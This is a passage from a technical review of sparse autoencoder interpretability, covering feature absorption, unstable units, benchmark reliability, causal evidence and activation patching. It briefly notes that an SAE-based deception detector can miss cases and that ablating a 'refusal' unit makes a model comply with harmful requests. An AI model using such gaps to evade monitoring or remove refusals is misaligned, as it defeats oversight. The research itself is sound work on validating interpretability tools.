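The sparsity penalty can produce this result. Suppose the network represents "lion" as $g + m$, where $g$ is a direction for "starts with L", $m$ is a direction for the animal, and the two are at right angles and have length 1. An SAE could rebuild the activation with two units, one for $g$ and one for $m$, each with an activation of 1. The penalty $\sum f_i \|d_i\|$ is then $1 + 1 = 2$. Or the "lion" unit could have the direction $g + m$, whose length is $\sqrt{2}$, and rebuild the activation by itself with a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours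 the one with the smaller penalty. Including $g$ in the "lion" unit loses no accuracy elsewhere, because "lion" always starts with L.

The general unit must now stay off for "lion", even though $g$ is present. Encoder weights of $g - m$ can achieve this. The reading is 1 on "lamp", which contains $g$ but not $m$, and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "lion", which contains both.

Suppose a text contains 10,000 tokens that start with L. The "lion" unit and other specific units absorb 1,500 of them, and the general unit fires on the other 8,500. The label "starts with L" is correct whenever the general unit fires, but the unit misses 15% of the tokens that start with L. An accurate label would have to list these exceptions, which a reader is unlikely to find in the strongest examples or a few random passages. The label "lion" is also incomplete, because that unit's direction includes the information about the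 first letter.

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive unit is not evidence that the information is absent. If a dictionary had a general unit for deception and a specific one for tax fraud, the general unit might stay inactive on a passage about tax fraud, even though the activation contained the same deception direction as in other cases. Anyone using the general unit to detect deception would miss this case.

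### Can a unit be taken apart further?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) required a list of such units to be unique, complete, and made up of units that can't be divided into smaller parts. They used two methods to test completeness and divisibility.

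The first method, stitching, moves units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a unit makes the reconstruction more accurate, the unit carries information the smaller SAE was missing. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In that case, Leask and colleagues replace the smaller SAE's overlapping units with the larger SAE's version.

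The comparison covered eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units, and two for Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 units had a unit for "make sure" that had no close counterpart among the smallest SAE's 768 units. Where this unit was active, the smallest SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 units, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, which was therefore far from complete.

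Other units in the larger SAEs each resembled several units in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A network that stores three colours and three shapes needs six features. An SAE with six units can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine units can instead have one for each combination and activate only "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine-unit version, even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

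They looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. The first SAE had 49,152 units. The meta-SAE had 2,304, and about four of them were active for each direction. It split a unit labelled "Albert Einstein" into parts for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

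The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the labels of a unit's parts and asked it to pick the unit's own label from five options. It was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. That test is fairly easy because the four wrong answers came from random units. A reader given "scientists", "German" and "famous people" can easily rule out rugby. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance unexplained, so the Einstein unit may contain something that its parts don't capture.

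Better evidence is that the meta-SAE's units had directions similar to those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from a small SAE, its reconstructions became only slightly worse. Many units in large dictionaries therefore seem to be combinations of units in small ones. Leask and colleagues leave open whether basic units exist, and they didn't test very large SAEs. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

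### Scores that repeat but mislead

Researchers might still rely on scores for the whole dictionary even if its units change from one run to the next. Chanin examined this in May 2026 for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random choices within the test. The average label score from automated interpretability was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.5% of the average. Repeating the labelling on one SAE should therefore give nearly the same average, but this doesn't show that another SAE would contain the same units.

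Two other tests gave results that make little sense. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the units most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers ablate the units related to gender. With 500 units ablated, both scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. TPP scores in this setting still varied by only 2.8% between repeats.

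Chanin then used artificial activations with known features, for which he could build a perfect SAE. On SCR with ten units ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. He points out that even an arbitrary calculation on an SAE's activations would give repeatable scores, so a repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. He couldn't check automated interpretability this way because artificial activations come with no text to label. The low noise of automated interpretability scores doesn't show whether they measure what researchers want, and Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs also scored well on it.

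Chanin trained four variants of one SAE type with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored highest with each seed. A researcher who trains each variant once and picks the one with the highest score may therefore be picking the luckiest seed.

These findings affect other studies that use SAEBench. TPP can fall while an SAE improves, so a steady TPP score is poor evidence that little training data is enough. Ghosh and colleagues took it as a sign of this when they found that TPP hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million training tokens.

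### Several correct maps, or a fault in the tool?

Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's dictionary as one useful way to divide the activation space into categories, which researchers can then divide further. This fits splitting well, because "digits in base64" is a subcategory of "base64". It doesn't fit absorption, where a general category wrongly leaves out a case because that case has its own feature. Differences in how finely SAEs divide the space also can't explain why two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same text, learn different categories.

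*Unstable Features* suggests an explanation for those borders. The directions of the units that rarely reappear together span fewer dimensions than those of the stable units, and the region they span is much the same in every run. The paper reproduces the effect with artificial data containing 80 unrelated features and 20 that all lie in one plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, while units for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. As with rotated factors in psychology, the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. If this also happens in real networks, the plane is a property of the network, but the axes that researchers label are a product of the SAE.

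Some evidence suggests that unstable units are less important. Removing them did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable units. Their labels also referred to fragments of words more often, with "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable units. But a unit can also fail to reappear because it represents something rare. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE fewer units than there were features in their artificial data, it recovered the common features much better than the rare ones. An unstable unit, such as the Supreme Court unit, might therefore represent a real but rare feature that other runs missed.

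A single failure to reappear therefore doesn't prove that a unit is an artefact, but it does mean that a claim about the network needs evidence from outside that one dictionary. Song and colleagues also argue on practical grounds against settling for whatever decomposition is useful, because researchers have to relabel the units if they change with every run.

A feature that reappears in every run may still be an artifact of the training method. SAEs with different seeds are all trained to keep few units active, so they may all contain a "blue square" unit, or a "starts with L" unit that does not activate on "lion". In Campbell and Fiske's terms, training again with a new seed repeats one method, so agreement between runs is evidence of reliability but not of convergent validity. Testing convergent validity would require a method without the same pressure toward sparsity, such as a probe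 trained on labelled examples of the concept.

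## Does correlation show what changing a feature would do?

Suppose researchers find a unit that fires whenever a language model refuses a request, and they find a similar unit in every SAE they train on the model. They label it "refusal" and expect the model to comply if they switch the unit off. Their evidence doesn't yet support this expectation, because they have only observed the unit and the refusals occurring together and haven't tested whether changing the unit affects the refusals.

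### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, each needing stronger evidence than the last. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using refusal as its example.

At the level of association, researchers ask whether an activation $h$ helps to predict refusal $y$, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. At the level of intervention, they set the activation to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, let the later layers run as usual, and compare the new refusal rate, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, with the ordinary one. The "do" means that they set the value instead of waiting for prompts that happen to produce it. At the level of counterfactuals, they take one harmful request that the model complied with and ask what change to the activation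 would have made the model refuse it.

A feature can correlate with a behaviour even if changing the feature would not change the behaviour. Suppose an early layer detects words about weapons and passes this information along two routes, one to a unit labelled "refusal" and the other to the layers that produce the refusal. The unit then predicts refusals very well, but switching it off has no effect on them.

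Joshi and colleagues place both SAEs and automated labels at the level of association, because a good label score shows only that the label predicts when the unit fires on new text. They think that establishing a feature's meaning takes counterfactual evidence, which they consider largely unobtainable for edits that nobody has run. The effects of an edit that researchers do run are easier to study than the effects of a drug, because a network can process the same prompt with and without the edit, while a patient cannot both take the drug and not take it.

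### Two units that always agree

A small example shows how little association can reveal. On every available prompt, two units are either both 0 or both 1, and the output equals them. At least three rules fit these data:

| Rule | Output when both units are 0 | Output when both units are 1 | Output after changing unit 2 from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output = unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output = unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
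| Output = 3 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Under the first rule, unit 2 has no effect; under the second, it determines the output; and under the third, it lowers the output. Each unit correlates perfectly with the output in all three cases, so more prompts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the rules, no matter how many were added. Any rule of the form $w \times \text{unit 1} + (1-w) \times \text{unit 2}$ also fits the data. Setting unit 2 to zero then gives an output of $w$, which can be any number.

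To identify the right rule, someone has to find a prompt on which the units differ, change one of the units, or read the rule directly from the network.

### What activations and outputs leave open

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this result. Let $H$ be the network's activation on a prompt and $F(H)$ the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activation. Steering adds the same direction on every prompt, while ablation subtracts what the unit contributes on that prompt.

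The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how quickly the output would change if each number in the activation changed slightly. For a small edit, the effect on the output is approximately the dot product of the edit and the gradient. Guo and colleagues call the average of this product over prompts the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Prompts reveal $F$ only at the activations they produce. Let $V$ contain every direction that one can build by scaling and adding differences between those activations. In the two-unit example the activations are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so $V$ contains only multiples of $(1,1)$. Now take a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and any observed activation $x_1$, and define another function:

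$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at every observed activation, so $F_\zeta$ and $F$ give the same outputs on all the data. But the attribution changes by $\bar{u}^\top\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If $\bar{u}$ is not in $V$, the attribution can take any real value, depending on the choice of $\zeta$. In the example, $\zeta = (2,-2)$ changes "output = unit 1" to "output = 3 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2".

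Correlations, differences between averages, significance tests and probe weights all come from the same activations and outputs, so when the result applies, none of them can identify the size or even the sign of the intervention's effect. The proof assumes that $F$ is smooth, that certain averages are finite, and that researchers have no prior reason to exclude the functions $F_\zeta$. For example, someone who already knew that the output depends on only one of the two units could reject the third rule.

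The average edit must also lie partly outside $V$. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the typical steering edit lay outside $V$. But they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With enough varied prompts, $V$ could fill the whole space, and this proof would no longer apply.

The result applies to someone who has only a record of activations and outputs. Interpretability researchers usually have the network itself, so they can compute $\nabla F$ exactly with one backward pass per prompt, the same kind of calculation used in training, or make the edit and observe the output. Researchers who use this access can tell whether the network computes $F$ or $F_\zeta$, which they can't determine from correlations alone.

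### Why a probe's prediction can be wrong

Researchers could still try to predict an effect from correlations. They could fit a linear probe that predicts the output from a unit's direction and multiply its slope by the size of the average edit. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, $\rho(\Delta)$, and show that it differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

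The Stein residual, $s$, arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose an activation $x$ is always 0 or 1 and the output is $3x^2 - 2x^3$. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the probe fits a straight line with a slope of 1. But the gradient is 0 at both values, so a small edit to $x$ has almost no effect.

The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises when an intervention changes one variable without changing others that vary with it in the data. If two units always have the same activation and the output equals unit 2, a probe on unit 1 has a slope of 1, even though steering unit 1 doesn't change the output. The same term appears when a probe reads only the last token of a prompt and the unit fires earlier. The probe then implies that ablating the unit changes nothing, whatever the ablation's real effect.

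The edit-gradient covariance, $e$, arises when the size of an edit and the output's sensitivity to it vary together. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the rest, and the output responds to the unit only on that one prompt, with a slope of 1. A gradient estimate of the drop from ablating the unit is 10 on that prompt and 1 on average. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average slope, 0.1, gives a drop of only 0.1. Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so its $e$ is zero.

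When the probe and the attribution differ, either could be closer to the effect of a large edit. In the curved example, changing $x$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, as the probe predicts, while the gradient predicts no change. Finding out which prediction is better in practice requires making real edits.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues ran such edits on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, each with one SAE. The tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical test of how much each unit helps to predict the output had selected 39 units for this task. Ablating the top-ranked unit hardly changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results,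 so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Across all the units selected by that test, the attribution for steering was typically 3 to 5% of what the probe's slope implied. It matched the measured effect of very small steering steps almost perfectly, but a gradient should do this by definition. Ablations are a better test because they remove a unit's whole contribution. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe did so in 17 to 35%.

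The probe's figures are below the 50% expected from guessing because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected units, even though the gradient predicted one. Almost none of these units fired on the last token, the only one the probe read. The low figures therefore don't mean that the probe usually gets the direction backwards. Probes that used averages over all the tokens avoided most of these near-zero predictions but still overstated the effects overall.

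The choice of measure also affected which unit looked most useful. The unit ranked highest by attribution had the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for the statistical test and 1 for the probe's slope. In these comparisons, the steering step was as large as the unit's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the attribution differed from the actual effect by more than half of the attribution's value for most units. Researchers can therefore use gradients to choose candidates with little computation, but those who plan to steer strongly still have to test the strength they intend to use.

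### Units with the right direction that never fire

To find the SAE unit for a concept, researchers sometimes train a probe for the concept and pick the unit whose direction is most similar to the probe's. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this kind of matching in a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the best-matching SAE unit and ablated it on inputs that contained only that feature.

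In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched units (77%) never fired on their feature, so ablating them had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 never did. In the abstract, Bal describes the 77% as a share of the features that pass a standard similarity cutoff of 0.90, but in the text names only one of the 17 as passing. When Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible training procedure, 18 features passed the cutoff in the poor SAE, and 3 of their units (17%) never fired.

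The two failures in the well-trained SAE arose because the toy network had stored some features as pairs of opposite directions, as Elhage and colleagues' networks did. The SAE gave each pair a single unit, which fires on one feature and stays at zero for the other. Bal's similarity score didn't take the sign of the direction into account, so the unit scored more than 0.999, an almost perfect match, even with the feature it doesn't fire on.

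Setting one of these units to a negative value strongly increased the feature it never fires on, although the SAE never produces negative activations. A unit can therefore fail an ablation test for a feature and still be useful for steering that feature.

These results come from one small synthetic network and very few SAEs, and Bal tested each feature alone. Bal also ran a version of the test on GPT-2 with 83 concepts and a much lower similarity cutoff of 0.5. Only seven concepts matched a unit, and one of those units never fired, so there were too few cases to estimate how common the problem is.

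### Do well-labelled units steer well?

Most labels describe the inputs on which a unit fires, but people often use them to choose units for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compared the two roles on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each unit, they listed the 20 tokens whose scores its direction raises most. Its input score is the share of these tokens among those that activate it most strongly:

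$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{number of top activating tokens that are on the list}}{\text{number of top activating tokens}}$$

The input score doesn't measure how accurate a label is. A unit that fires on "bridge" and makes the model more likely to output "river" could have a perfect label and an input score of 0.

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the unit. They then looked at the listed token that the model ranked highest. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the output score is the change in the following quantity:

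$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{N}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Few units had both a high input score and a high output score. One unit from an early layer fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at first, then made the model repeat "school". A unit from a late layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical in the last third.

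When Arad and colleagues kept only units with high output scores, steered texts contained about twice as many of the listed tokens. This result is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether amplifying a unit promotes those tokens. AxBench, a collection of steering tasks, is a fairer test. A language model judges whether each text expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, keeping only the high-scoring units raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

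Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores published by AxBench's developers, which were lower than those of their own unselected units. The gains over those unselected units were about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Selection also removes the concepts whose units steer badly, which raises the average relative to methods tested on every concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07.

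Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and tested whether those with better label scores were also better for steering. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 0.298, which corresponds to the SAE with better labels also steering better in about 65 of every 100 pairs.

They then recalculated the steering scores using only units that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. The rank correlation fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the drop may have occurred because the label scores still described the whole SAE, while the new steering scores covered only the selected units. The study also can't show whether a well-labelled unit steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE. On that question, Arad and colleagues cite Paulo and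 colleagues, who found a weak negative correlation between label scores and causal effects.

### Labels taken from outputs

Researchers who want a label that predicts what a unit does to the output can write the label from the unit's effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One, VocabProj, builds on the usual calculation for output-based names, which needs only the network's weights. A language model writes a label from the 50 tokens whose scores the unit's direction raises most and the 50 it lowers most. The calculation from weights skips the layers between the unit and the output, so it works less well for units in early layers.

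The other method, TokenChange, is an intervention. The researchers run 32 random passages through the network, fix the unit at a high value, run the passages again, and average the change in each token's score. The language model then writes a label from the tokens that changed most. The label is therefore based on causal evidence, but that evidence covers only the value and passages tested, and it doesn't show that the network uses the unit this way in ordinary runs.

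Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels describe a unit's effect on the model's output. They steered the model with the labelled unit and with two random units, then asked another language model which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels written from outputs usually did better on this test than labels written from the strongest activating passages, but usually did worse on a test of which inputs activate the unit. Combining both sources usually gave the best results on both tests. Even with the best labels for residual-stream units, though, the other model picked the right set of texts only about two thirds of the time.

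One unit shows why both sources are useful. It fires on sentences about business and competition and raises the scores of words about war. Neither description alone would suggest that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output labels by hand for 100 units whose labels passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 units and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, they described different parts of a combined meaning, or the output label was a broader version of the input label. Disagreement is probably more common among units in general, because this sample excluded units whose labels failed a test.

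Output labels also helped find inputs that activate units that had never fired on the available text. The researchers used the labels and the tokens behind them to build about 1,600 short prompts per unit. At least one prompt worked for 62% of the silent units in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. In most successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. A success is weak evidence that the label was right, because with so many attempts per unit, randomly chosen tokens might also have activated some of these units.

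## Does a successful intervention confirm the name?

Suppose researchers ablate a unit labelled "refusal", and the model starts to comply with harmful requests. They then steer with the unit, and the model refuses to give a soup recipe. These results are causal evidence of what the two edits do. Calling the unit "refusal" also suggests that the unedited model uses it to refuse, which is harder to establish.

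Researchers usually take a successful ablation to show that a unit is necessary for a behaviour, and successful steering to show that it is sufficient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits both conclusions to the conditions tested. A unit named "refusal" might be necessary for refusing requests about weapons, while a different unit handles requests about fraud. Steering may also skip the computation that ordinarily activates the unit, so it can't show when or why the model activates the unit without steering.

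### Separating the edit from the SAE's error

An intervention on an SAE unit can have an effect that has nothing to do with the unit. Let $h$ be the network's activation, $z$ the list of SAE unit activations, $D$ the matrix of unit directions and $b$ the SAE's constant offset. The reconstruction $b + Dz$ misses part of the activation, the error $e = h - (b + Dz)$. To edit a unit, researchers change $z$ to $z'$. If they then pass the decoded result to the later layers, those layers receive

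$$b + Dz' = h + D(z'-z) - e$$

Ablating a unit in an SAE and replacing the model's activation with the resulting reconstruction also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the model gives the word "bridge" a score of 5.0. Replacing the activation with its unedited reconstruction lowers the score to 4.2, and ablating the unit as well lowers it to 3.9. The total drop is 1.1, but only 0.3 of it comes from the unit.

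Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that puts the error back:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z'-z)$$

If $z' = z$, this returns the original activation exactly. Ablating unit $j$ subtracts its contribution, $z_j d_j$. The error may still contain some information about the concept, so the behaviour may survive the ablation. The edited activation may also be one that no input would produce.

### A route the network does not ordinarily use

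Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an edit can change the output exactly as a name predicts by a route that the network doesn't ordinarily use. They studied activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from a run on input $A$ into a run on input $B$. It is possible to copy only the reading along one direction $v$ of length 1:

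$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

Their simplest example is a network with three units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Unit 3 does the copying. Unit 1 follows the input perfectly but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 would have a strong effect on the output, but it is always 0.

The diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ lies in the plane formed by units 1 and 2. In this plane, the activations are $(5,0)$ for an input of 5 and $(1,0)$ for an input of 1. Their readings along $v$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so patching along $v$ from the first run into the second adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2,2)$, giving $(3,2)$. Unit 3 is still 1, so the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5.

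| Copied from the run with input 5 | Units 1, 2 and 3 after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The reading along $v$ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

The reading along $v$ correlates perfectly with the input, and patching it has exactly the expected effect, but these results do not establish that the network stores its input along $v$ and uses it from there. The patch moves a signal from a unit that doesn't affect the output into a unit that is normally idle. Copying both units completely has no effect, because unit 2 then stays at 0.

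Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. The model has to finish sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", where the correct last word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, pass along which name came first. A feed-forward layer between these heads seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless looked for the name order in that layer using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as desired.

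A patch's effect is the percentage by which it reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the model gives the two names equal probability, and above 100%, it gives the wrong name the higher probability.

| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
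| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer behaves like the diagonal in the small network. Most of its effect depends on a component that the layer doesn't pass on to the rest of the model, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Feed-forward layers can have many such components. This one computes 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768 combinations of them, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on what follows. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks, so DAS can also find directions that the model uses.

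### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject that term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test, because even a direction that everyone accepts can fail it.

Their example is unit 3 in the small network, whose direction is $(0,0,1)$. Moving along $(0,-1,2)$ doesn't change the output, since $2\times(-1)+2=0$, so the part of unit 3's direction that lies along it doesn't affect the output. Removing that part leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so it produces only 20% of the full effect.

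This figure depends on the length of the remainder. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full output of 5. Rescaling does the same for the diagonal direction, because a network with a single output number responds to only one direction of change. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than unit 3 does. The calculation by Wu and colleagues is therefore less damaging than it looks, but they are right that the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

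They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch changed only about 4% of the answers. In one demanding set of tests in their own work with DAS, about 85% of the answers typically changed as predicted. They add that a patch can remove half of a preference while lowering the probability of the right name only from 0.505 to 0.5025. That objection has less force here because GPT-2's odds for the right name are ordinarily about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of those log-odds lowers the odds to about 6 or 7 to 1, a substantial change even though the right name remains more likely.

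Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov's group trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only make the model return the other answer, without encoding landmarks' locations in general.

The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and also found the name order in the residual stream, where patching changed 70% of the answers as predicted, but hardly at all in the feed-forward layer, where it changed 4%. The groups disagree about how to describe a direction that has an effect only when someone patches it. Wu and colleagues consider such a direction a fact about the network, which one can also read as computing $x - x + x$, where two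 copies of the input normally cancel and the patch separates them.

Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, and that in the small network a different choice of axes makes the diagonal look like the ordinary route. But they think it is unlikely in real models. They found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers, so training can't have put them there. They also expect such directions in nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model, and it would be surprising if all those layers contained signals that cancel. This argument assumes that dividing a model into attention heads and feed-forward layers is meaningful. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024.

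### Edits that work in the wrong place

The more freedom researchers have in designing an edit, the weaker its success is as evidence about the place they edited. Makelov and colleagues connect their result with an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues, who could change a fact in a language model by editing layers that didn't seem to store it. An edit can give the model a new way to produce the answer, whether or not the old way used that layer.

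Earlier researchers had used probes to choose a small set of attention heads, then made a model more truthful by editing those heads' outputs. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested whether this success shows that truthfulness is located in those heads. Wang and Veitch adapted a whole-model training method to find the best possible edit for any given set of heads. Editing randomly chosen heads this way could work as well as training the full model. A successful edit at the probe-selected heads is therefore little evidence that they encode truthfulness, unless equally thorough attempts to edit other heads fail.

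In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. If the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers use these maps to test whether a network follows the algorithm. They patch a variable and count how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. DAS uses linear maps, but causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require linearity.

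This is possible because a sufficiently flexible map can, in effect, compute the answer the algorithm requires and choose an activation that makes the later layers produce it. The researchers then attribute the map's computation to the network. Sutter and colleagues reached a perfect score on the task with Mary and John using language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. This means that a high score is informative only if the map is simple. The result doesn't refute tests with linear maps, but the theory provides no criterion for how simple a map has to be.

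### Activations that no input produces

In the small network, the patch sets unit 2's activation to 2, although no input ever moves it from 0. Steering often has the same problem more obviously. If a unit's activation never exceeds 10 and researchers fix it at 50, they may trigger a later computation that begins only at 30. The effect is real, but it doesn't show what the unit does at 10.

One precaution is to try a range of strengths and see whether the effect already appears at ordinary ones. Another is to use values that the network produces itself. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) proposes testing labelled units by copying activations from a prompt in which the relevant property is different. This isn't a complete solution, because values that are natural individually may form an unnatural combination. In the small network,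 for example, the reading along $v$ also came from an ordinary run.

### Features whose removal changes nothing

An ablation can also fail to change the output even when the name is right. Suppose unit A ordinarily writes 1 to the output, and unit B writes 1 only if A hasn't. Ablating A leaves the output at 1 because B takes over, and ablating B leaves it at 1 because B was inactive. Only ablating both brings the output to 0. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although A produces the output in every ordinary run.

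Language models contain such backups. McGrath and colleagues found that later parts of a model can become active when researchers ablate an earlier one, and GPT-2 has backup attention heads for the task with Mary and John. To detect a backup, researchers can ablate several candidates together or hold the later parts at their values from the ordinary run. In the example, holding B at 0 while ablating A lowers the output to 0, which shows that A was in use.

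### Effects on other concepts

Steering with a feature named "positive sentiment" should make a text more positive without changing its tense or topic. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tested this with synthetic sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "science", the researchers chose the SAE unit that correlated with it most. They fixed this unit at five times its highest activation, kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much every concept changed.

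Judging by the correlations, each unit seemed to respond to only one concept. Steering with a unit strengthened its own concept, but usually changed several others too. The study's selectivity score divides the effect on the intended value by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across two models, three types of SAE and two sets of training data.

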